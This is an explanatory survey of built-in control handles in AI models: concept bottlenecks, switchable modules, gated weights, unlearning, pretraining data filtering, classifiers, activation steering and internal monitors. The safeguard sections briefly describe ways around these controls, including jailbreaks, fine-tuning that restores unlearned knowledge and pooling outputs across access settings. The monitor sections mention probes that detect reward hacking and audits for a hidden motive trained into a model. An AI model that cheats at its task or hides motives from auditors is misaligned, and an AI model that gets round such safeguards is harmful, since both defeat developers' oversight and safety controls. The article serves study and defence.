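# Concept bottlenecks, switchable modules and other control handles built into AI models

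## What a built-in control handle is and what it must do

A control handle is a part that developers design into an AI model so that an operator can read it, override it or switch it off while the model is in use. Most models have no such part. Developers train the whole network at once to produce good outputs, and training determines how it stores what it learns. Anyone who later wants to know whether an X-ray model took a bone spur into account, or wants a language model to stop drawing on virology, has to search the finished network for the part to read or remove. Developers who build in a control handle instead choose that part in advance and train the model to use it.

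### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table of embeddings. This list, often thousands of numbers long, is the token's hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, each with two main blocks. The attention block brings information into a token's hidden state from the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms each hidden state separately. Each block adds its result to the hidden state rather than replacing it. This is called a residual connection, and it also lets information pass a block unchanged. After the last layer, the output head, or unembedding, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts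 these scores into probabilities.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each block does, and a large model has billions of them. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the model computes new hidden states for every text. An intervention is a change that an operator makes to these internal values, or to which parts are active, while the model runs and without retraining it.

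Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token of a training text, and a formula called the loss scores the prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The gradient of the loss measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinarily, any example may change any weight. Gradient routing, which underlies several of the handles now under study, uses each example's label to limit which weights that example may change.

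In pretraining, developers run this procedure on a very large body of general text. In fine-tuning, they continue it on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, including fine-tuning on model answers and reinforcement learning. A handle installed during pretraining must still work after all this later training.

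### The main kinds of handle

The plainest example of reading and overriding a model's concept values is in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a network trained to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. One of its layers, called a concept bottleneck, has ten units, each trained to match a clinical finding such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. The network computes the grade from those ten values alone. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept values and f turns those values into a grade. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can type in the correct value and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues trace the idea to face and animal recognition systems of 2009, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy.

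A removable module is a separate block of weights that can be switched on or off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) placed small extra MLPs beside the main one in each layer, one for each special subject, and sent each subject's training texts through its own module. Each layer adds up the outputs of the active modules, so an operator can remove the virology module's contribution by changing one multiplier from 1 to 0. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are also parallel blocks, but a learned router selects which of them process each token.

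An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a trained model, and a gated adapter has a control that sets whether, or how much, the added weights are used. A model's main weights can be gated in the same way. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) rewrote a model's weight matrices as sums of simple pieces in a fixed order and let the operator keep only the first g pieces. Lowering g reduces the range of computations the model can carry out, and raising it again restores them.

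In all these cases, switching a part off means leaving it out of the computation, which an operator can undo, while removing it means deleting its weights. This difference matters even in a very small network.

### A handle in the smallest case

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, built a handle simple enough to check by hand. Their network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. The input is a colour, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The encoder turns it into four numbers, which give a point in four-dimensional space, and rescales them so that the point lies at distance 1 from the centre.

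Training alone would arrange the colours on this sphere in whatever way suited reconstruction. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed one point of the arrangement by adding a term to the loss, 1 − ẑ·v, where ẑ is a colour's position and v is the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0). The term is zero when ẑ equals v and grows with the angle between them. It applied only to samples labelled "red", about 83 out of 96,064, and the labels were deliberately noisy. Another term kept the colours from bunching together. In the version with the results below, about 108 further labels drew vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes, which made the arrangement easier to read but was not needed to control red.

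Switching red off takes one subtraction:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ·v)v

Since v is the first axis, this sets the first of the four numbers to zero. That removes almost all of the vector for pure red, which is at or near (1, 0, 0, 0), but doesn't affect colours whose first number was already zero. The model's weights don't change, and red comes back as soon as the operator stops subtracting.

The expected damage can be calculated in advance. Without its input, the decoder's output depends only on its biases, the constants it adds whatever the input. Fraser and Wielopolski assumed that these produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so each of the three channels is wrong by 0.5, and the mean squared error is ⅓ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ¼. The measured error for red rose from 0.000 to 0.284, while the errors for lime and purple stayed at 0.000. The paper calls ¼ a theoretical bound, but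 it is an estimate that depends on the assumption of middle grey. The trained decoder produced a darker grey, so the estimate and the measured error need not match exactly.

The subtraction also damaged colours near red, and the damage rose with the square of their similarity to red. This is expected because the length removed from each colour equals its similarity to the red axis. Whether the partial loss of orange counts as a fault depends on what the operator meant by "red".

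Permanently removing red was harder. When Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed the weights that write to and read from the red axis, the error rose by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, because nothing in training had reserved the axis for red alone. They then trained a version with five numbers in the middle and extra loss terms that pushed all colours off the axis early on, so that red could settle there alone. Zeroing the weights in that version raised the error for red to 0.343 without measurably harming cyan. This method was less reliable, however. Over 60 training runs, their score for how selectively the change affected red averaged 0.86, with a spread of 0.15, compared with 0.95 and 0.02 for switching red off in the first version. The errors for individual colours come from the most selective of the best models in each batch of 60.

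Colour is among the easiest concepts to work with because people agree on what counts as red. The decoder also receives only the numbers from the middle layer, whereas residual connections in a language model let information bypass any single layer. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether an anchored concept would stay where they put it in such a model.

### Five questions to ask of any handle

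*A control handle must represent the concept it is labelled with.* An operator who overrides the bone-spur unit relies on it to represent bone spurs. According to Koh and colleagues, the validity of any intervention depends on this match, which they estimate by comparing the model's concept values with the true ones on held-out examples. They caution that if those examples are skewed, a model that has learned only a correlate of bone spurs can still score well. A unit can also carry information beyond its named concept, which researchers call leakage, and a high score on the concept does not rule this out.

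A correctly labelled unit may still have no effect on the model's output. Koh and colleagues describe a network that predicts concepts and a diagnosis from the same image, but on separate branches. Even if its concept values are excellent, editing them doesn't change the diagnosis. The second question is therefore *whether using the handle changes behaviour as intended*. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measure this with an intervention success rate in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. If a feature is supposed to represent references to Paris, they turn it up and check whether Paris appears in the text.

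*Does it leave everything else unchanged?* Cyan failed this test. In language models, Bhalla and colleagues scored interventions on whether they succeeded and whether the text stayed coherent, meaning grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and did worse than asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. The experiments covered features that researchers had located after training, in models of at most eight billion weights. The results are a reason to try building the handle in, but they don't show that a built-in handle does better.

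*Does the handle survive further training?* A developer who has put a capability into a module will usually go on training the model, and an ordinary loss does nothing to keep the capability there. Roland and colleagues run a hard version of this test, called a relearning test. With the relevant module off, they fine-tune the model on 512 text sequences from the missing subject, roughly half a million tokens, and measure how much ability comes back. Any model will learn a subject given enough data, so the useful comparison is with how much a model never trained on the subject learns from the same sequences, not with zero.

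*Does it withstand someone trying to get round it?* Attackers can rephrase a request, run a program that searches for a prompt that works, or cooperate. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, point out that users with different switch settings can pool their answers to get everything that any one of them can reach, so a provider has to check combinations of settings as well as each setting. The paper also distinguishes a gate, which removes the capability, from a filter, which only withholds the output. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read the right answer off the hidden state, can tell the two apart. If the model's answers are no better than chance but the probe succeeds, the model still has the knowledge and the handle only hides it.

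Not everyone who builds handles requires all five. Rauba and colleagues set four requirements for theirs: a precise and reversible setting, a real restriction on what the model can compute, a stable trade-off against usefulness, and different effects on different tasks. None of the four concerns retraining or attack.

### Measuring whether knowledge is gone

Much of the work on switchable parts concerns dangerous knowledge, which is hard to test for safely because a thorough public exam on bioweapons would itself be a hazard. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by writing questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so pure guessing scores 25%. A low score suggests that a model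 lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help one, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

WMDP is usually paired with MMLU, which tests whether a model has kept its general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU as a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Random guessing again scores 25%. People without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates that experts would score about 89.8%. Researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge hope the model's WMDP score will fall towards 25% while its MMLU score stays the same.

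One way to attempt this without a handle is unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to suppress knowledge it already has. The standard example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. RMU fine-tunes the model on a loss with a forget part and a retain part. The forget part pushes the hidden state at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction on hazardous texts, at a magnitude that later layers process poorly. The retain part penalises any difference from the original model's hidden state on harmless texts. A coefficient balances the two parts, and only the weights of three layers need to change.

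On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, RMU cut the biosecurity score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the average MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But scores dropped sharply in the MMLU subjects closest to the target, virology and computer security, so the method also removed harmless introductory knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the weakness of such methods to changing the hidden state without selecting the features that matter.

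It is less clear how deep the suppression goes. Probes on the hidden states did only slightly better than guessing. An automated prompt search broke the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in under 50 steps, but got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than erase it, and Roland and colleagues cite later work in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly restored unlearned capabilities.

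With data filtering, the developer acts earlier, removing hazardous texts before pretraining so that the model never learns from them. Roland and colleagues treat a set of separately trained models, each filtered for a different group of users, as the gold standard for controlling access. This is very expensive because every combination of permissions needs its own training run, so their modules aim to approximate the same result with a single run. Li and colleagues note that even after filtering, someone who can fine-tune the model may put the missing information back.

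### Query access and holding the weights

How much protection any of these methods gives depends on what the other party can access. A user with query access can send text and see outputs but cannot change the weights or the switch settings. Vanagas and colleagues claim security only when users are limited to query access and the provider checks each user's identity before applying that user's settings. They state that their gates do not withstand changes to the weights.

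Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on private hardware, inspect every hidden state, fine-tune it at will and turn a switched-off module back on. The developer therefore has to remove the module entirely before releasing the model, and the remaining model has to resist relearning. Some providers instead let customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own service without handing over the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU with this arrangement in mind. They left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model, reasoning that a provider can always apply unlearning last, immediately before serving the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.

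## Deciding whether to build a handle in or rely on other safeguards

A developer who wants to keep a language model from helping with bioweapons has easier options than building a handle into it. They can train the model to refuse, screen its inputs and outputs with a second model, check who its users are, or leave dangerous text out of the training data. They can also search the trained model for something to steer or monitor. A built-in handle is worth the extra work only if it does something these options can't.

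### Refusals and classifiers

In refusal training, developers reward a model during post-training for declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model tends to answer but doesn't remove its knowledge. Users can often extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past safeguards, and anyone able to fine-tune the model can train the refusals away. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) attribute this weakness to the order of training. Pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training mostly makes them easier to use, so a safeguard added during post-training must suppress capabilities the model already has.

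Providers also run classifiers, separate models that read each request and answer, or the main model's hidden states, and block what looks dangerous. Someone who holds the weights can leave the classifier out. For a provider that keeps the weights private, though, classifiers have the advantage that it can retrain one after a new attack without changing the main model. New attacks keep coming, and Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks that take few resources still get through. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to find jailbreaks, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated attacker that at least matched their combined findings.

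A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap reported in the company's August 2026 risk report. Deleting a module would rule out this kind of failure, but switching it off would not, because somebody still has to set the switch correctly for each group of users.

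### Different access for different users

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same question, and a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes refusing borderline requests by default and giving verified users access to whole categories of knowledge. For instance, gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and work on viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each output to a category, and the system checks whether the user has access to it. Verification establishes who is asking, but the knowledge is still in one model behind one classifier, so an output assigned to the wrong category can reach a user who shouldn't have access to it.

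The provider can instead offer different models to different users. If the public model never learned the virology, a jailbreak can extract much less. To get such a model, the developer has to change the training data.

### Separate models trained on filtered data

Anthropic tested filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples. One model in each pair trained on unfiltered data, and the other trained only on documents that a classifier had scored as harmless. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the team reports as a relative reduction of 33%. Filtering did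 not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology questions.

The filter did little visible damage, but the filtered model still got two thirds of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on WMDP. The unfiltered model didn't score far above chance to begin with. WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the score measures only part of what the filter was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues leave open how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning would bring back.

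Their difficulties with labelling matter just as much here, because a module for weapons knowledge would need the same labels. The team had no labelled documents, so it used a language model to generate harmful and harmless ones, then compared classifiers on them. The best was a large model following written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents flagged.) Running it over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a small fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94. When the team added the large model as a second check on the small one, the resulting filter slightly *raised* the WMDP score compared with no filtering, so a good score on the labelling test didn't predict the effect on the trained model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from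 the synthetic ones.

Finer labels seem to help a great deal. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, and labelled individual tokens rather than whole documents. They either left the medical tokens out of the loss, so the model read them without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. With the placeholder method, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exams, and the effect of filtering grew with model size. They also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered models, which counters a common worry that a model must know a subject to decline it properly.

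These results suggest that filtering can achieve more than Chen and colleagues' modest reduction. But medicine is a proxy, chosen because models this small have too little dangerous ability to measure, and a whole field is easier to filter out than only its few hazardous parts.

Even with a perfect filter, developers must train a separate model for each set of permissions. If N subjects can each be allowed or withheld independently, that means 2^N models. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives the examples of 16 models for four subjects and 65,536 for sixteen.

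That count overstates the practical problem, since few providers would want every combination. A developer could also train one filtered model and then train copies of it further on the withheld text for registered users, which should cost far less than training each model from scratch. Each copy would still need its own post-training, safety tests and servers, so modules become more attractive as customers need more combinations. If they need only two, a filtered model and one specialised copy may be enough.

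If no user should have a capability, the developer can filter the relevant material out of the training data instead of building a switch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this approach for open-weight models, where the developer can't rely on refusals or classifiers once other people have the weights.

### The argument that later tools come too late

Tools that work on a finished model require no pretraining. A probe detects a concept in the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder converts the hidden state into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature, and the hope is that it stands for something recognisable. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.

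Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which introduces Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer, argues that tools such as probes and written chains of reasoning are flawed because they explain a model that wasn't trained to make those explanations valid. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. A probe may therefore find information that the model never uses, and a written chain of reasoning may sound right even though the model reached its answer another way.

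Guide Labs asks two things of an explanation before calling it faithful. It must predict what happens when an operator changes the part it describes, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind, since otherwise the result shows only how the model behaves in a state it has never met. A concept layer can meet the first demand by arithmetic. Suppose the score for an output token is

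score = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

where each φ is the contribution of one concept and ρ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Deleting the contribution φ₂ then changes that token's score by exactly φ₂. A probe on an ordinary model offers no such guarantee.

A built-in layer also keeps the same list of concepts from one training run to the next. Without one, developers may have to search for features again in each new model. Two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so a feature found in one may have no counterpart in the other.

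The arithmetic is sound, but it guarantees only that a unit's effect can be calculated exactly, not that the unit's name is right. Guide Labs acknowledges that a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender would still have an exactly calculable effect. The argument also establishes only that later tools *may* fail, and how often they do has to be measured.

### How well later tools work

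Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the hidden states of the image model CLIP. They scored how well each feature matched a named visual concept. To test whether a feature could also steer output, they gave a system that answers questions about pictures a blank white image, forced the feature to a fixed value, and asked for one word describing the image. They counted the "dog" feature, for example, as steerable if the answer was "dog" or something close to it.

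Only 18.84% of features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, and the paper concludes that most are not directly useful for explanation or control. But because the cutoffs are averages, a large share of features would fall below them in any autoencoder, however good. A more informative result is that 49% of the features with above-average interpretability were also above average in steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing what a feature appears to mean is therefore little help in predicting whether turning it up will have the expected effect.

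The autoencoder's coverage was also uneven. It had features for 96% of the concepts in a small, standard visual set, but for only 55% to 73% of those in two larger sets related to ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on, so an operator can't count on finding a feature for a particular concept.

This partly supports Guide Labs, but Kulkarni and colleagues also found a remedy that didn't require retraining the image model. They deleted the least useful features and trained a small concept bottleneck alongside the remaining ones, using a list of concepts that the user supplies. Interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average. Much of the trouble seems to come from relying on whichever concepts an autoencoder happens to find, and a developer can avoid that by specifying the concepts, even after pretraining.

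Steering has improved as well. The simplest method takes the average hidden state for harmless examples, subtracts the average for toxic ones, and adds the difference, v, at every token, which also disturbs text that needed no correction. Later methods add a gate that decides when to intervene. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add further gates that decide which of the numbers in the hidden state to change:

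h ← h + α · g · (m ⊙ v)

Here h is the hidden state, α is the steering strength, and g is a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The list m contains a 1 for each number in h to be steered and a 0 for each to be left alone, and ⊙ multiplies m and v entry by entry. A number gets a 1 only if its values reliably differ between toxic and harmless examples and its current value looks more like the toxic ones.

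On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Gemma-3, a model with four billion weights, produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. An existing gated method called DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and adding Fereidouni and colleagues' gates reduced it to 0.48% within the same limit on lost capability. This required no training of the model. The gates were less effective at keeping a model off a topic such as babies or football. When the researchers combined them with another existing method, the topic still came up 49% as often as before in Gemma-3 and 61% as often in the smaller Qwen-3.

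Steering that halves how often a model mentions football may be good enough, since that is a matter of style. Halving how often it gives instructions for growing a pathogen would not be, because a single complete answer can cause the harm. The steering is also a separate step in the software that runs the model, so anyone with the weights can skip it.

### Reading without controlling

Some later tools aim only to detect a problem. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. Guide Labs' objection to probes has less force here because a detector only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the cheating, even if the signal doesn't cause it.

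Other monitors translate internal activity into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how one copy of a model explains a hidden state in writing while another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In one test, automated or human auditors had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations, against less than 3% with other tools. But the explanations sometimes contain invented details, and in May 2026 Anthropic considered that they needed too much computation for large-scale monitoring, since explaining each hidden state takes hundreds of tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* makes the more basic objection that a text can be good enough for rebuilding the hidden state without describing it accurately.

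Demand for monitors that read hidden states is nonetheless growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned from trying to understand networks fully towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors of internal activity has become more urgent. But the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

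A concept layer or module covers what its designers named in advance. Monitors also have to catch behaviour that nobody thought to name, and a built-in handle doesn't help with that. The preceding discussion is therefore not evidence for building handles in.

### The argument against building in

The main drawback of a built-in handle is that the developer has to commit to it early. If a classifier misplaces the line between safe and dangerous virology, the provider can retrain it, but correcting the same mistake in a module may take another pretraining run. Developers of the largest models have reason to be wary of that, and the evidence so far comes from smaller models. Anthropic helped to develop the modules that Roland and colleagues tested, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not put them in any production model and isn't sure it ever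 will. The post also notes that the experiments measured next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks.

Labs may decide whether to build in a handle based on performance rather than safety. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that leading labs will pick whichever method reduces general ability less, and that gradient routing reduced it more than filtering did in early experiments. The commenter acknowledges that those experiments used very small models.

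Labelling data adds to the work of building a handle in. About 83 labelled samples were enough to fix the position of red in a small autoencoder, but Guide Labs annotated more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. Labelling only a few hazardous subjects takes much less work, and a developer who already filters data has most of the labels. The forum post also argues that gradient routing handles dangerous text missed by the labels better than filtering does, because a model that can use the virology module benefits less from storing the same facts elsewhere.

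A developer must also guess, before training, what operators will want to control. Kulkarni and colleagues found gaps in what an autoencoder discovers by itself, but a developer's list of what to control has gaps too, and the developer may learn of them only after release. A sensible compromise is to build in handles for the few subjects that are certain to matter and use tools that are easier to change for the rest.

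Overlap between wanted and unwanted skills is the hardest of these problems, and better engineering may not solve it. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for filtering or modules to separate them. A classifier has more flexibility because it can judge each request, and the same facts about a virus may be used for a vaccine in one conversation and a weapon in another. A switch inside the model also doesn't stop it from looking up a missing fact if it has web access.

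For these reasons, a provider with a removable module would still need classifiers and identity checks. The module is worth building when the subject is broad enough to label and known before pretraining, and when some users need access to it and others must not have it. The table shows how the choice changes in other cases.

| What to control | Labels before training? | Who holds the weights? | What fits |
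|---|---|---|---|
| Findings behind a diagnosis or similar judgement | Yes, from experts | Provider or user | Concept bottleneck |
| Hazardous subject that vetted users need | Yes, at least roughly | Provider | Removable module, with identity checks and classifiers |
| Hazardous subject that no user should have | Yes, at least roughly | Anyone | Filtered training data, or a module deleted before release |
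| Hazardous subject in a model already trained | Too late for pretraining | Provider | Classifiers first; removable experts if they pass relearning tests |
| Overall capability for each customer | Not needed by subject | Provider | Gated weights |
| Tone or habit, such as toxic language | Not needed; contrasting examples afterwards are enough | Provider | Gated steering |
| Behaviour that nobody has yet named | No | Provider | Monitors and classifiers rather than a built-in handle |

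## Building a concept bottleneck into a classifier and checking it for leakage

A concept bottleneck suits tasks in which experts already justify their conclusions with named findings, as radiologists do when they grade an arthritic knee. To build one, a developer needs training images labelled with the final answer and the value of each concept. Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary image classifier, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that penalises differences between each unit's output and its concept's label. After training, the model predicts the concepts from the image, so it needs no more concept labels.

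In the earlier formula f(g(x)), g is the encoder and f is the predictor. The concept loss L_C measures how far the encoder's concept values, ĉ = g(x), are from the true values c. The task loss L_Y measures how far the predictor's answer is from the true answer y.

### Training the encoder and the predictor

In *independent* training, the encoder minimises L_C(g(x), c) and the predictor minimises L_Y(f(c), y), both using true labels. The predictor therefore learns from true concept values, but in use it receives the encoder's imperfect estimates.

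In *sequential* training, the developer trains the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs. This lets the predictor adjust to the encoder's usual errors.

*Joint* training adjusts both halves at once to minimise

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary classifier whose units need not match any concept. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. Only in joint training can the task loss change the encoder. That can make the answers more accurate, but it also rewards the encoder for putting anything useful into the concept units, whether or not it belongs there.

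### One correction, worked through

Suppose a bottleneck distinguishes two North American cuckoos by three concepts. (The numbers here are invented.) Its predictor computes

s = 3 × (yellow bill) + 2 × (reddish wings) + 1 × (large white tail spots) − 3

and converts s into the probability that the bird is a yellow-billed cuckoo, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In one photograph the bill is in shadow, and the encoder gives the three concepts values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. Then s = 0.3 + 1.4 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.5, the probability is 38%, and the model answers "black-billed cuckoo".

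A birdwatcher who can see the yellow on the bill replaces 0.1 with 1. Now s = 3 + 1.4 + 0.8 − 3 = 2.2, the probability is 90%, and the answer changes to "yellow-billed cuckoo".

Correcting a concept can be harder when the predictor receives logits, which are unbounded scores that the model would normally convert into probabilities. A logit has no natural value for "certainly yes". Most of Koh and colleagues' bird models used logits, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training data values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

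### Results on knees and birds

The knee experiment used 36,369 X-rays, ten clinical findings, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues measured error as root mean square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical distance from the true grade. An ordinary network had an error of 0.441, the independent bottleneck 0.435, and the sequential and joint bottlenecks 0.418. The bottleneck therefore didn't reduce accuracy. The sequential model also needed only a quarter of the data to do about as well as the ordinary network.

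The harder task was to identify 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The ordinary network got 17.5% of test images wrong, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck and about 24% for the other two bottlenecks.

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most from a full correction because its predictor had learned from true values. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and reported that correcting all ten findings reduced the independent model's error from 0.44 to 0.16.

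*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for birds. Its joint bottleneck identified 71.0% of test birds before any correction. This was lower than Koh and colleagues' starting accuracy because the set-up differed. Accuracy rose to 90.4% when 40% of the attribute groups were corrected and to 98.0% when all were.

The bird result is less impressive than it looks, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. A complete list of true attributes is therefore almost enough to identify the species. The simulated expert also never makes a mistake. The X-ray result is better evidence, because patients with the same grade can have different findings and most of the corrected values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a bottleneck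 together might outperform either alone, but say showing this would take careful studies with people.

Two of their other results suggest that accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a bottleneck. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when they replaced its predicted findings with the true ones. And when they replaced the small three-layer predictor with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

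A bottleneck can also make a classifier rely less on irrelevant parts of the picture. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the encoder is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

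### Choosing which concept to correct first

Experts rarely have time to check every concept, so the order in which they check them matters. In the cuckoo example, correcting the bill was enough to change the answer. If the birdwatcher had started with the tail spots and raised their value from 0.8 to 1, the probability would have reached only 43%, and the answer would still have been wrong. Correcting the wings as well would have raised the probability to 57%. A correction helps most when the model's estimate is far from the truth and the concept has a large weight in the predictor.

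For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues used held-out data to choose one fixed order for correcting the findings, which they applied to every patient. Correcting the first two gave the independent model about half the improvement it got from correcting all ten. For the birds, they chose attribute groups at random, and a large gain took several corrections because many of the groups had little to do with the bird in the picture.

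A better method chooses the next question for each image. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds this step to independent and joint bottlenecks and reports similar findings for both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made the choice part of training. Their bird model learned to select questions, and its accuracy rose faster than with random questions, even on noisy images. These methods need extra computation and change only how quickly accuracy improves, because the order makes no difference once the expert has corrected every concept.

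### Bottlenecks for incomplete lists of concepts

Radiologists use the ten knee findings to assign the grade, so the list contains nearly all the information needed to predict it. Few tasks have such a complete list. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a quarter of the bird attributes, their joint bottleneck's accuracy fell to 56.5%, while an ordinary network scored 71.4%. Several later designs recover the lost accuracy by also passing the predictor information outside the listed concepts.

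A *hybrid bottleneck* adds units without labels beside the concept units. These form a residual channel, a path for whatever the concepts don't capture.

A *post-hoc bottleneck* starts from an already trained network. For each concept, the developer looks for a corresponding direction in the network's hidden state. The developer then scores images along those directions and trains a small predictor on the scores, without retraining the large network. A residual version also lets the predictor use the hidden state directly.

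*Concept embedding models* replace each concept's single number with a vector. From the image, the encoder computes one vector for "present", v⁺, another for "absent", v⁻, and a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

An expert corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the program sets a random selection of these probabilities to their true values so that the predictor learns to respond to corrections.

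The table gives Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' results for birds. Each pair of figures is the share of species identified correctly before correcting any concepts and after correcting all available ones.

| Model | All attributes | A quarter of the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 71.0% → 98.0% | 56.5% → 79.6% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 73.7% → 98.1% | 72.1% → 87.5% |
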